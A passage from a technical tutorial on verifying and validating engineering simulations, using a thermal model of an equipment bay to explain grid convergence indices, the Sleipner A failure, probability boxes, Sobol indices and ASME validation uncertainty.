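where g is an unknown constant. Subtracting neighbouring equations removes F:

f₂ − f₁ = g h^p (r^p − 1)

f₃ − f₂ = g h^p r^p (r^p − 1)

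Dividing the lower equation by the upper one leaves r^p, so the observed order is

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

The equation for f₂ − f₁ also gives the error on the fine mesh, g h^p = (f₂ − f₁) / (r^p − 1). Subtracting that error from f₁ gives the extrapolated answer:

F = f₁ − (f₂ − f₁) / (r^p − 1)

The bay's team runs its model at 50 W on three meshes, each with half the spacing of the one before, and gets 83, 79 and 78 °C. The differences are 4 and 1, so r^p = 4 and p = 2, which matches the code's formal order. The estimated error on the finest mesh is 1/3 °C, so the extrapolated answer is 78 − 1/3, or about 77.7 °C.

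The error can be smaller or larger than the last difference between meshes, 1 °C here, although Roy says that researchers sometimes report that difference as the error. In his example, two meshes differ by 5 per cent. The error is about 0.7 per cent if the method is third order and the spacing halves, but about 9 per cent if the method is first order and the spacing shrinks by a factor of only 1.5.

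The team needs to keep more digits than it displays. The 83, 79 and 78 °C above are exact, but if they had been rounded, the original values could be 82.55, 79.45 and 77.55 °C. The differences would then be 3.1 and 1.9 °C, the observed order 0.7, and the extrapolated answer about 74.5 °C.

### The grid convergence index

There is no guarantee that the extrapolated answer is right. Roy points out that the exact answer is as likely to be above it as below it. If the team quoted a band around 78 °C with a half-width of 1/3 °C, it could therefore have only about 50 per cent confidence that the band contains the exact answer. In 1994 Roache proposed widening the band with a safety factor, F_s, and called the result the grid convergence index ("grid" is another word for mesh):

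GCI = F_s × |f₂ − f₁| / (r^p − 1)

Engineers usually divide this index by f₁ and report a percentage. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so leaving the index in degrees makes more sense for the bay.

Roache recommends a factor of 1.25 when three meshes give an observed order that matches the formal one, and 3 when there are only two meshes and the engineer has to assume the order. For the bay, the three-mesh index is 1.25 × 1/3, or 0.42 °C. With only the two finest meshes, it would be 3 × 1/3, or 1 °C. The model's temperature rise is proportional to power, so at 60 W, the power at which the team must decide, these figures become 0.5 °C and 1.2 °C. Only the three-mesh index meets the team's 1 °C limit. The index is also one term of the validation uncertainty in the later comparison with the bench test.

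The factor of 1.25 is based on experience rather than proof. Roy cites a study by Eça and Hoekstra, who used at least sixteen meshes for each of a wide range of flow problems and found that the factor worked well on the finer meshes. A second group got good results on five flow problems. In 2004 Roy wrote that the right factor for 95 per cent confidence was still debated, so it is safer to treat the index as a reasonable allowance for error than as a precise confidence interval.

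A small index is also no evidence that the code is correct. The faulty wall code gives peaks of 0.9603, 0.9543 and 0.9529 on its three meshes. The observed order is 2.0, as it should be, and the index is 0.0006. The real error is 0.047, more than 75 times the index, and only the comparison with the manufactured solution reveals it.

Good refinement studies take a lot of computation. Halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight, so two halvings would take a mesh of the bay from 20,000 cells to 1.28 million. Engineers can refine by a smaller factor, and Roy says factors as low as 1.1 can work on simple meshes, but the answers from the different meshes then differ by less, and other errors distort the result more easily. The team also can't reduce the computation by refining only around the hottest chip, because the formulas assume the same factor everywhere.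 Veluri and colleagues had to write their own program to refine irregular three-dimensional meshes evenly, since they knew of no commercial software that would do it without degrading the cells.

### When the grids are too coarse

The derivation assumes that one error term dominates, which is true only when the cells are small enough. This range of cell sizes is called the asymptotic range. The formulas still produce numbers outside it, but the results may not be reliable.

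Suppose the bay's team had started with a mesh twice as coarse as its coarsest, and that this mesh gave 84 °C. Second-order behaviour would have given 99 °C, so the mesh is outside the asymptotic range, perhaps because its cells are too large to represent thin parts of the casing. A team that could run only the two coarsest meshes would have seen 84 and then 83 °C. Assuming second-order behaviour, it would have extrapolated to 82.7 °C and calculated an index of 1 °C, even with the cautious factor of 3. The answer on a very fine mesh is 77.7 °C, more than 5 °C below the 83 °C result.

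A third mesh would have given a warning. With 84, 83 and 79 °C, the differences are 1 and 4 °C and the observed order is −2, which means that the differences grow as the mesh is refined. In other cases the answers go up and then down, and the formula involves the logarithm of a negative number. Roy says that the extrapolation is unpredictable far outside the asymptotic range and that no safety factor is sure to be large enough.

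Results from three meshes can still match the formal order by luck, and the best protection is to run a fourth mesh. The second-order formula predicts that halving the spacing again would bring the bay's computed temperature to 77.75 °C. If the run gave 76 °C, the team would have to discard its estimate.

The problem can also affect only part of a solution. Roy and a colleague calculated the heating of a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound. Across three meshes, the errors shrank at second order along almost the whole surface, but not at the point where the model switches abruptly from laminar to turbulent flow. Richardson's method assumes a smooth solution, so estimating the error in the heating at that point would have required another method.

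### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a submersion test. It went under within 18 minutes of a loud bang, and nobody was hurt. Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991) put the cost of the structure alone at 1.3 billion kroner, or $194 million. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a teaching problem from the engineering simulation association, gives about $700 million for the whole incident.

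The base was a cluster of concrete cells. Where three cells met, they enclosed a small triangular space, called a tricell, which filled with water when the structure went down. The water pressed on the tricell's walls from one side, and the walls had to carry that load as shear, the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The designers had calculated the forces with a finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces, much as the bay's model does. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports the findings of an investigation by Statoil, the field's operator. The analysis used 23,000 elements, and in the area that failed it gave shear forces only 53 per cent of the correct values.

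The investigators blamed the analysis for underestimating the forces, but they also found that the designers had arranged the steel reinforcement badly at the corners and had not designed the joint between the walls separately. They concluded that the joint would have been wrong even with the correct forces. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the wall had no stirrups, the steel loops that resist shear, where it failed, because the analysis had underestimated the load. Extending the stirrups higher up the wall, or making certain other bars about half a metre longer, would have let the tricell withstand roughly another 20 metres of water.

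None of these accounts mentions a programming mistake. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute, traced the error to an inaccurate finite-element approximation of the tricell, made with the widely used program NASTRAN. Verifying the code would therefore probably not have prevented the loss. When engineers later analysed the tricell more carefully, they predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the real structure had failed, although they already knew that depth.

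NAFEMS shows how easily the mistake could happen. It built a simplified model of the tricell and calculated the shear by a common method, adding up the stresses the program reported across the critical section. On coarse meshes, the shear on one side of the section had the wrong sign. Even on the finest mesh, the answers from the two sides differed by about 20 per cent. On a simpler model of one wall, some errors grew as the mesh became finer, and getting within 5 per cent took 32 elements along each edge, a mesh that NAFEMS accepts many engineers would consider excessive.

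A hand calculation would have given the correct shear, because the wall is symmetrical and each end carries half of the water load, whatever the mesh. According to NAFEMS, the original engineers do not seem to have made this check, but the designers of the replacement platform used calculations of this kind. The investigators also found that few people had evaluated the computer results independently.

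The bay's team can make a similar check by adding up the heat leaving the outer surfaces in its 50 W run. The total should be 50 W. If it came to 27 W, the team would know something was wrong without refining the mesh.

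## Carrying uncertainty in the inputs through to the answer

The bay's engineers now allow 0.5 °C for mesh error at 60 W. That allowance does not cover uncertainty in the inputs, which include values for the casing's dimensions and materials that nobody knows exactly. Suppose that these give the bay's thermal resistance a standard uncertainty of 2.7 per cent, or 0.030 °C per watt. A standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the probability distribution that describes a value. The model multiplies resistance by power, so the temperature has a standard uncertainty of 50 × 0.030 = 1.5 °C in the 50 W bench test and 1.8 °C at 60 W.

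That calculation is short because the bay has one uncertain input and a simple formula. Most simulations have many uncertain inputs and no formula, so engineers have to run the model repeatedly with different input values.

### Listing the inputs and sorting them

The list starts with every model input, such as geometry, material properties and boundary conditions. In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) advise treating an input as uncertain unless strong evidence shows that its uncertainty hardly affects the answer. The bay's intended use fixes the power at 60 W and the surroundings at 22 °C, so both are known for this decision.

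An aleatory input has a probability distribution. For an epistemic input, Roy and Oberkampf use an interval and treat no value inside it as more likely than any other. Whether an input is aleatory or epistemic depends on the question. In their example, a factory makes parts nominally half a metre long. The length of a part picked at random from the line is a random variable, but the length of one particular part is a fixed number that someone could measure. Similarly, the 2.7 per cent for the bay's resistance describes how much bays differ across a production run, but for the one prototype on the bench it describes the team's uncertainty about a fixed number.

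An input can also combine random variation with lack of knowledge. If the factory has measured only three parts, the part lengths still follow a distribution, but nobody knows its mean or standard deviation well. Roy and Oberkampf then give each of these an interval.

### Monte Carlo sampling

For aleatory inputs, the simplest method is Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each input.
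2. Convert it into a value of the input, using the input's cumulative distribution, which gives the probability of being at or below each value. For the bay, 0.90 corresponds to a resistance of 1.159 °C per watt, because 90 per cent of bays have less.
3. Run the model with that value. The result here is 91.5 °C.
4. Repeat this N times and sort the results from lowest to highest. Each one carries a probability of 1/N.

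For the bay at 60 W, 95 per cent of the results fall between 85.6 and 92.8 °C. The mesh error widens this range by 0.5 °C on each side, to 85.1–93.3 °C. The wider range is still within the limit, but it does not yet allow for error in the equations. Roy and Oberkampf add numerical error to the ends of the range because they treat it as a bias, like that of a badly set thermometer, rather than as random scatter.

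The number of runs needed depends on how rare the event is. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate from N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). Estimating a probability of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 9,900 runs, regardless of how many inputs the model has.

### What a uniform distribution hides

Suppose the team considers mounting its production bays on a rubber pad. All the pads come from one batch and add the same resistance, which the supplier says is between 0 and 0.2 °C per watt. At 60 W, the pad would add between 0 and 12 °C, and the bay would overheat if the pad's resistance exceeded 0.18 °C per watt. For now, we ignore the differences between bays.

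Many analysts would assume that every value in the supplier's range is equally likely, which gives a 10 per cent chance of overheating. Now suppose that the pad has several layers and the supplier gives a separate range for each. The analyst draws each layer's resistance independently from a uniform distribution:

| Layers | Range for each layer (°C per watt) | Range for the whole pad | Calculated chance of overheating |
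|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 2% |
| 4 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1% |

The risk falls by a factor of about 100 although the team has learned nothing about how much heat the pad blocks. With four layers, the total exceeds 0.18 only if all four values are near the top of their ranges, which rarely happens when they are drawn independently. The percentages are also easy to misread as the share of bays that will overheat. As with the flawed weapon design, either all the bays overheat or none do, and the supplier's figures are consistent with both.

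### Nested sampling and the probability box

Nested sampling uses two loops to keep epistemic and aleatory uncertainty separate. The outer loop repeatedly chooses a set of values for the epistemic inputs. For each set, the inner loop runs a full Monte Carlo calculation over the aleatory inputs, which produces one distribution of the answer.

For the bay, the outer loop steps through the pad's resistance and the inner loop draws the resistance of individual bays:

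| Pad's resistance (°C per watt) | Average temperature at 60 W | Share of bays above 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2 °C | Practically none |
| 0.05 | 92.2 °C | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 95.2 °C | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.2 °C | 16% |
| 0.20 | 101.2 °C | 75% |

Each row represents a whole distribution. Plotted together as cumulative curves, the distributions fill a band whose outer edges form a probability box, or p-box. The share of bays that overheat lies between almost 0 and 75 per cent. The temperature that 95 per cent of bays stay below is between 92.2 and 104.2 °C. An engineer who has to guarantee a requirement uses the unfavourable edge.

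If the team had sampled the pad's resistance from a uniform distribution in the inner loop, it would have got a single estimate, that 12 per cent of bays would overheat. That is an average over all the possible resistances, and the share that would overheat with the actual pad could be far from it.

The outer loop has to find the input values that give the most extreme results. The largest of ten random draws between 0 and 0.2 is typically about 0.18, which would put the worst case at 50 per cent of bays instead of 75. Roy and Oberkampf therefore describe the outer loop as a search for the combination of values that gives the widest band. They recommend Latin hypercube sampling, which divides a range into equal slices and draws one value from each, and in their own example they also include the endpoints. In other models the worst value may lie in the middle of a range, so checking only the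 endpoints could miss it.

Roy and Oberkampf's example is a wind tunnel designed for air at eight times the speed of sound. If the air in the test section falls below 80 kelvin, it can condense and damage the models inside. A single simulation gives 85.3 K, which looks safe. The temperature of the air supply varies from run to run, so they treat it as aleatory. The effective radius of the test section depends on whether the flow along the walls is smooth or turbulent, which is unknown, so they treat the radius as an interval from 0.13 to 0.14 metres. They use ten values of the radius and draw 100 supply temperatures for each, which gives 1,000 runs. After adding allowances for numerical error and for error in the equations, they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of falling below 80 K is between 0 and 25 per cent. Most of the spread comes from the supply temperature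 and from the allowance for error in the equations, which is based on invented measurements. The example therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence that the method's bounds are right.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Sobol indices divide the variance of the answer among the inputs. For an answer Y and an input X_i, the first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, fix X_i, average the answer over all the other inputs, and see how much that average varies as X_i changes. The index is the share of the variance that the team could expect to remove by learning X_i exactly. The total index also counts the effects that X_i has in combination with other inputs:

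S_Ti = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

where X_~i means every input except X_i. This is the share that would remain, on average, if the team learned everything else.

Suppose the question covered bays in the field, where the power varies with a standard deviation of 3 W and the surroundings with one of 1.5 °C. The variance of the temperature then has these parts:

| Source | Contribution to the variance (°C²) | First-order index |
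|---|---|---|
| Power | (1.12 × 3)² = 11.29 | 0.67 |
| Resistance | (60 × 0.0302)² = 3.29 | 0.20 |
| Surroundings | 1.5² = 2.25 | 0.13 |
| Power and resistance together | (3 × 0.0302)² = 0.01 | – |

The total variance is 16.84 °C², which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 °C. Learning the power exactly would reduce the standard deviation to 2.4 °C, so measuring the power would help more than measuring the resistance. The total indices are almost the same as the first-order ones because the inputs hardly interact.

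The model can be extended with a fan that blows from the left or the right, and a bay that faces left or right, with all four combinations equally likely. If the vents face the fan, the bay runs 3 °C cooler, and otherwise it runs 3 °C hotter. This adds 9 to the variance, bringing it to 25.84. Knowing only the fan's direction, or only the bay's, does not change the expected temperature, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total indices are 9 / 25.84, or 0.35. A team that used first-order indices to decide which inputs to ignore would drop two inputs that together account for about a third of the variance.

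Sobol indices need a distribution for every input, so when an input's uncertainty is epistemic, they depend on the distribution the analyst assumes. NASA avoided this in one of its uncertainty challenges by giving the unknown constants as intervals and asking teams which intervals, if narrowed, would most reduce the spread of the predictions. The teams did not know how far each interval would shrink, and an engineer planning a measurement usually doesn't either. *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* (2026) presents a method for ranking inputs that keeps epistemic and aleatory uncertainty separate, and tests it on the pressure over a wing section with eleven uncertain inputs.

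### Surrogate models and the error they add

If one run of the bay's code takes an hour, 9,900 runs for each of ten pad values would take more than 11 years of computer time. Engineers often replace the simulation with a surrogate, a formula that is quick to compute and is fitted to a limited number of runs.

A Gaussian process is a common choice of surrogate. It assumes that the answers at nearby settings are correlated. Suppose the temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and one run comes out 4 °C above average. At a nearby setting with a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate predicts 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 °C above average, with a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 2.2 °C. At a distant setting with a correlation of 0.1, it predicts 0.4 °C above average, and the standard deviation is still almost 5 °C. The surrogate therefore estimates its own error, but this estimate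 depends on the assumed correlations. If the real simulation jumps between two settings, for example because a flow becomes turbulent, the surrogate can smooth over the jump and underestimate its error. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (National Research Council, 2012) lists accuracy away from the fitted runs as a problem that still needs research.

Near a limit, a small surrogate error can greatly change the estimated share of cases that exceed it. With a pad resistance of 0.15, 16 per cent of bays exceed 100 °C. A surrogate that predicts temperatures 1 °C too low would give 6 per cent, and running a million samples would make that figure more precise without correcting the error. The team should therefore compare the surrogate with fresh runs of the full code, especially near the limit.

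### The dispute between interval and Bayesian methods

Supporters of probability boxes object to inventing distributions. Roy and Oberkampf argue that engineers know only that each value in an epistemic interval is possible, and that sampling a value from the interval does not give it a probability. In a talk on another of its challenges, NASA (2017) makes the related point that the philosophical distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty has to affect the mathematics.

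Bayesians use a probability distribution to express how strongly the evidence supports each possible value of an unknown constant, and update it as data arrive. In the pad example, a careful Bayesian would not treat four layers of the same rubber as independent, and if their values rise and fall together the risk goes back to 10 per cent. A Bayesian can also keep the two loops separate, so that uncertainty about the constant is not mixed with variation between bays. With a uniform distribution for the pad, the team could then report a one-in-four chance that more than 16 per cent of bays would overheat, which is more informative than "between 0 and 75 per cent". Safta, Sargsyan and colleagues combine Bayesian calibration with nested sampling in *Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Model Calibration, Validation, and Risk Analysis*, their answer to a NASA challenge.

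Intervals also involve judgement. If the supplier had said 0.25 instead of 0.2, the worst case would have risen from 75 to 99 per cent of bays. The p-box depends heavily on the endpoint, which may be the figure the supplier thought about least.

The strongest argument for the Bayesian approach is that it can learn from data. Suppose the team fits a pad to a prototype and measures a total resistance of 1.17 °C per watt. The bay itself accounts for about 1.12, with a standard uncertainty of 0.03, so the pad adds about 0.05 with the same uncertainty. Updating the uniform distribution with this measurement cuts the chance that a new bay overheats from 12 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Strictly, the measurement excludes nothing in the supplier's interval, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. An interval analyst can instead use a 95 per cent confidence interval for the pad,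 from 0 to about 0.11, which puts the share of overheating bays between 0 and 1 per cent but brings probability back into the analysis.

After one measurement, both methods suggest that the pad is probably acceptable. They disagreed badly only when there were no data, when the Bayesian figure came mostly from the assumed distribution. Without data, the p-box seems the better guide, because its width shows that the team should measure the pad before deciding. The bay's team keeps its original mount, so the pad plays no further part.

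### The second AIAA challenge

In the AIAA's second uncertainty challenge for aerodynamics, which its organisers summarised in 2026, participants applied both approaches to the same problem. *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification* (Davis and Renganathan, 2026) describes the task. Participants received lift, drag and pitching-moment data for a wing section with a flap, at seven combinations of wing angle and flap angle. Each value and each angle came with an interval. Participants had to predict the uncertainty in all three quantities at four other combinations, using XFOIL, a fast aerodynamics program. In the hardest case, the flap was at 15 degrees, but the data only went up to 10.

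The two teams interpreted the intervals differently. Davis and Renganathan, at Penn State, treated the intervals on the measured quantities as 95 per cent ranges of a normal distribution, and sampled the uncertain angles for their predictions uniformly between the stated limits. A team at Liverpool treated the inputs as intervals. *VV&UQ framework*, a page in the documentation for the uncertainty software PyUncertainNumber, outlines the team's method, which also uses Gaussian processes and other surrogates to reduce computation. Scott Ferson, a member of the team, led the development of probability bounds analysis, the theory behind the p-box.

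In the published data, lift rises by about 0.064 per degree of flap, so the stated uncertainty of 0.1 degrees in the flap angle shifts lift by about 0.006. The treatment of the angles matters because this shift is comparable to the interval on the lift measurements, which is ±0.009.

Even within one team, the choice of method made a large difference. Davis and Renganathan fitted a surrogate to 100 XFOIL runs and checked it against another 100. They then corrected it with the seven data points in two ways, one using only the middle of each point's interval and the other also using its width. They aimed to have 95 per cent of their predicted values fall inside each of the intervals that the organisers later released for the four test cases. When they used the widths, between 94.2 and 95.8 per cent fell inside across all twelve predictions. When they used only the middles, the share ranged from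 11 to 100 per cent. The lowest share was for drag in the hardest case, where using the widths gave 95.1 per cent.

The 95 per cent target is an assumption. If the released intervals are hard limits, all of a prediction's values should fall inside them, and the cruder correction achieved this in seven of the twelve cases. Davis and Renganathan count those seven as failures because the predicted spread was much narrower than the interval. The cruder correction still missed badly on the other five, so it does worse under either interpretation. Their paper appeared after the organisers had released the answers. They report using the answers only for checking, but a good match is weaker evidence than it would be for a blind prediction.

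## Comparing the simulation with experiments

The team can attach two uncertainties to the bay's computed temperature of 78 °C at 50 W. The inputs contribute a standard uncertainty of 1.5 °C, and the mesh contributes about 0.2 °C if the team treats the mesh's index of 0.42 °C as two standard uncertainties. Neither figure covers error in the equation itself. Only a measurement on a real bay can test the equation, and many measurements are not good enough to do so.

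### What makes an experiment fit for validation

Engineers test most prototypes to find out whether the product works. A technician might run the bay at 50 W for an afternoon and write down "81 °C, room about 20 °C". This note is good evidence that the bay stayed below 100 °C that afternoon, but poor evidence about the model, which needs the surrounding temperature as an input. If the room could have been 2 °C warmer or cooler than noted, the prediction is also uncertain by 2 °C, and a 3 °C gap between prediction and measurement is much weaker evidence of an error in the model.

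Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, reserve the term "validation experiment" for one whose main purpose is to assess a model's predictive capability. They want experimenters and modellers to design the test together, simulate the planned set-up beforehand, and measure every starting and boundary condition the simulation needs. For the bay, a trial simulation might show that the temperature drops steeply near the hottest chip, so a thermometer glued a few millimetres out of place would misread by several degrees. The team would also need to measure the power the heaters draw, the air temperature close to the casing, any draught, and the heat that escapes through the bolts into the bench. A production bay has no bench, so a model that ignores the bolts could predict production bays correctly and still not match the test.

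The experimenters should also estimate random and systematic errors separately, because repetition reduces only the random ones. If the bay's reading scatters by 0.6 °C from run to run and the thermometer's calibration is uncertain by 0.8 °C, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 °C. Averaging four runs cuts the random part to 0.3 °C and the total to 0.85 °C, but more runs cannot bring the total below 0.8 °C.

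Old data from the literature often lack this information. *Validation and Uncertainty Quantification for Wall Boiling Closure Relations in Multiphase-CFD Solver* (2018) examined how well a fluid-flow code predicts boiling at a heated wall, using measurements from a published paper that did not give details such as the number of repeated readings. The study therefore assumed a normal distribution for the measurement error. This is reasonable, but it makes the assessment of the model depend partly on a guess about that error.

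Finally, Roy and Oberkampf want the comparison to be blind, meaning that the experimenters give the modellers all the inputs and boundary conditions but withhold the measured outputs until the predictions are made. An analyst who knows that the measured temperature was 81 °C can always find something to adjust, such as assuming that the contact between a circuit board and the casing is a little worse than the handbook value, or that the air is a little stiller. Each change is defensible, but together they amount to unrecorded calibration.

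### From single effects to the whole system

A test of the complete bay is the most realistic one, but it is also the hardest to learn from, because a disagreement could come from any part of the model. Easterling (2001), in *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Models*, proposes a suite of experiments that runs from single phenomena up to tests of the whole system. For the bay, the suite might look like this:

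| Level | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single effect | Heat flow through a flat sample of the casing material | Joints, moving air, radiation |
| Subsystem | One heated circuit board alone in the casing | Heat from the other boards |
| Whole system, bench | The complete prototype with electric heaters | The cabinet and neighbouring equipment |
| Whole system, in service | A production bay where customers use it | Control of the surroundings, and most of the instruments |

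When the simulation and experiment disagree at a higher level, agreement at the lower levels narrows the search for the cause. If the casing sample and the single board both behave as computed but the full prototype does not, the engineers can look at how the parts affect each other before they question the conductivity.

Agreement in the subsystem tests does not show that the whole model is right, because some effects appear only when the parts are together. Suppose the bay has two boards, one above the other, and the lower one warms the rising air by 6 °C. In the subsystem tests, each board sits alone in air at 22 °C, and the model matches both exactly. In the complete bay, the upper board runs about 6 °C hotter than in its own test. A model that gives every board air at 22 °C therefore passes all the lower-level tests but underpredicts the upper board's temperature in the complete bay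 by about 6 °C.

Small errors can also all go in the same direction. Suppose the heat crosses three equal resistances in series, and component tests have measured each to within 4 per cent. If the three errors are independent, the total resistance is uncertain by 4/√3, or 2.3 per cent, which is 1.3 °C of the bay's 56 °C rise. If the same miscalibrated heat-flow meter caused all three errors, the total is off by the full 4 per cent, or 2.2 °C.

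Roy and Oberkampf (2011) say that model-form uncertainty is difficult to identify when engineers have data only on subsystems but need predictions for the complete system. The National Research Council says that a well-designed set of experiments can support stronger statements about untested conditions than observations from a single source, but that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how close a set of tests is to the intended use. The bay's team has a whole-system bench test, so it avoids the worst of the problem of predicting from subsystem data, although the test leaves out the cabinet and the neighbouring equipment.

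### Comparison error and validation uncertainty

The bench thermometer reads 81 °C. The comparison error is the simulated value minus the measured one:

E = S − D = 78 − 81 = −3.0 °C

The model is 3 °C too cold, which is the dangerous direction. Part of that gap may be numerical, input and measurement error, and the team has a standard uncertainty for each. If the three errors are independent, their variances add whatever their signs, which gives the validation uncertainty:

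u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

For the bay, u_val = √(0.2² + 1.5² + 1.0²) = 1.8 °C. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) gives E ± 2u_val as the interval that contains the model error with about 95 per cent probability, if the errors are normally distributed. Here the interval is −3.0 ± 3.6 °C, or −6.6 to +0.6 °C.

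Before the test, the team wrote down a criterion allowing a difference of at most 3 °C between the computed and measured temperatures. The model just meets it, with a difference of 3 °C. But the interval shows that the criterion was too simple, since errors in the equations could make the computed bay temperature more than 6 °C too low.

The calculation also shows which improvements are worth paying for. The input uncertainty contributes 68 per cent of the variance, the thermometer 30 per cent and the mesh about 1 per cent. Measuring the prototype's own dimensions and conductivity, instead of using typical values for production bays, would therefore reduce the variance most, while refining the mesh would make almost no difference.

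A shared error is one of several things that can make the sum wrong. Suppose the same thermometer measures both the bay and the surroundings and reads 0.8 °C high. The simulation starts from the surrounding temperature, so S and D are both 0.8 °C too high and the error cancels in E. A formula that treats the two readings as independent counts this error twice, even though it has no effect on E. ASME treats measured variables that share an error source as a separate case.

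Researchers also disagree about how to include the error from the mesh. Roy and Oberkampf treat numerical error as a bias and would keep it out of the sum of variances. If the team instead adds the full index of 0.42 °C to each end, the interval widens to −7.0 to +1.0 °C. The change is small here, but it would matter if the mesh were coarse and the experiment good.

The method also assumes that numerical and model errors can be separated. In some turbulence simulations, the equations depend on the cell size, so refining the mesh changes the model as well as the accuracy of the solution. *Verification and Validation* (2021) describes a strategy for such simulations that removes this dependence and so separates the two kinds of error.

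Romero (2020), in *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space*, objects to adding the whole error interval from a validation test to later predictions, because this can count some uncertainties twice. Uncertainties in the experiment, such as the thermometer's, do not carry over to later uses of the model, but uncertainties in the model do. The bay's uncertain resistance belongs to the model, and the team already includes 1.8 °C for it in the prediction at 60 W. Adding the whole interval of −6.6 to +0.6 °C as model error would count the resistance twice. Romero would first check whether the model's own range of predictions covers the measurement, within the experimental uncertainty. At two standard uncertainties the model gives 75 to 81 °C, which just covers it.

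### Several measurements at once

V&V 20 covers a specified variable at a specified point. A supplement, ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (2024), combines measurements from different places or times, or of different variables, into one assessment. It accounts for uncertainties that the measurements share.

Suppose that the prototype has four thermometers with independent errors, and that each reads 3 °C above the simulated value at its position. Each gap alone is 1.7 times its uncertainty of 1.8 °C, which is unremarkable. Averaging the four gaps reduces the uncertainty from the thermometers, but not the uncertainty from the resistance, because all four predictions use the same uncertain value. The average gap has an uncertainty of √(0.2² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.6 °C and is 1.9 times as large, so the three extra thermometers add only a little information. Treating all the errors as independent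 would give an uncertainty of only 0.9 °C, and the 3 °C gap would wrongly appear to be strong evidence against the model.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

If the team replaced the bench thermometer with one whose uncertainty is 3.0 °C instead of 1.0 °C, and it also read 81 °C, the validation uncertainty would rise to 3.4 °C. The 3 °C gap would then be smaller than the uncertainty, and the model would seem to pass more easily, although the team would know less about it.

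A classical hypothesis test works this way. It starts from the assumption that the model has no error and rejects the model only when the gap is too large for the other uncertainties to explain, here more than two standard uncertainties. Suppose that the team goes in the other direction, buys a thermometer good to 0.1 °C, and measures the casing's properties, which cuts the input uncertainty to 1.0 °C and leaves the prediction at 78 °C. The three cases, calculated before rounding, compare as follows:

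| Experiment | Validation uncertainty | Model error lies between | Test of "no model error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor thermometer | 3.4 °C | −9.7 and +3.7 °C | Passes easily |
| Original | 1.8 °C | −6.6 and +0.6 °C | Passes |
| Better thermometer, measured casing | 1.0 °C | −5.0 and −1.0 °C | Fails |

The model fails only the best experiment, although that experiment gives the most favourable worst case for the model's error. Judging a team by its number of passes would therefore reward it for using poor thermometers. Every model has some error, so with enough good data this test would reject all of them, including the useful ones.

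The main problem is what the test checks. The National Research Council suggests either a confidence interval for the difference or a test of whether the difference exceeds the tolerance allowed by the intended use. Suppose the team can accept a model error of up to 8 °C at 50 W. The original interval then lies entirely within the tolerance, the better experiment's lies well within it, and the poor thermometer's extends beyond it, so under this approach better measurements make it easier to show that a good model is accurate enough.

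The confidence interval is still more useful than a pass or fail verdict, because it shows where to improve the model. *Validation in Fusion Research* (2008), a set of guidelines for simulating fusion plasmas, gives an example that compares a simulation with measurements at a series of points. The simulation's error exceeds the 90 per cent confidence interval only at one end of the range, where the measurements are relatively precise, and the guidelines conclude that future improvements should focus there. A single pass or fail for the whole series would have hidden this pattern. The guidelines also warn that first attempts at validation often give large errors and wide intervals.

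### Comparing whole distributions

So far the team has compared one prototype with one prediction. Production bays vary, so for a population of them the model predicts a distribution of temperatures, with a mean of 78 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C at 50 W. A model could predict the correct mean but the wrong spread.

The area metric compares the two distributions in full. Let F(x) and G(x) be the shares of predicted and measured temperatures at or below x. G(x) rises in steps, one for each measurement. The metric is the area between the two curves:

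d = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Suppose the team tests four bays and measures 79, 80, 82 and 83 °C. The measured curve lies to the right of the predicted one almost everywhere, so the area between them is the difference between the averages, 3.0 °C. If the readings are instead 74, 77, 79 and 82 °C, their average equals the predicted 78 °C, but the area is still 1.3 °C because they are much more spread out than predicted.

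Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, describe three advantages of the area metric. The result does not depend on who calculates it. It has the same units as the quantity of interest, so if that quantity is a temperature, an engineer can read the area in degrees. When the prediction and the measurement are both single numbers, the area is the difference between them.

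The area metric can also miss serious errors, as Ferson and colleagues show with an example. A weather model that predicts summer temperatures in winter and winter temperatures in summer can get the year's distribution of daily temperatures exactly right. The area would then be zero, even though the predictions for individual days would be badly wrong. They argue that the good score is deserved if the model claims to predict only the distribution, and not the temperature on each day.

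Romero's criticisms are harder to answer. Different faults can produce the same area. If every bay ran 1.3 °C hotter than predicted but the spread matched the prediction, the area would be 1.3 °C, the same as for the second set of readings. The first fault calls for correcting the average, but the second requires finding out why the bays vary so much. Romero prefers to compare the statistic that matters for the decision, such as a high or low percentile, though he is recommending his own method.

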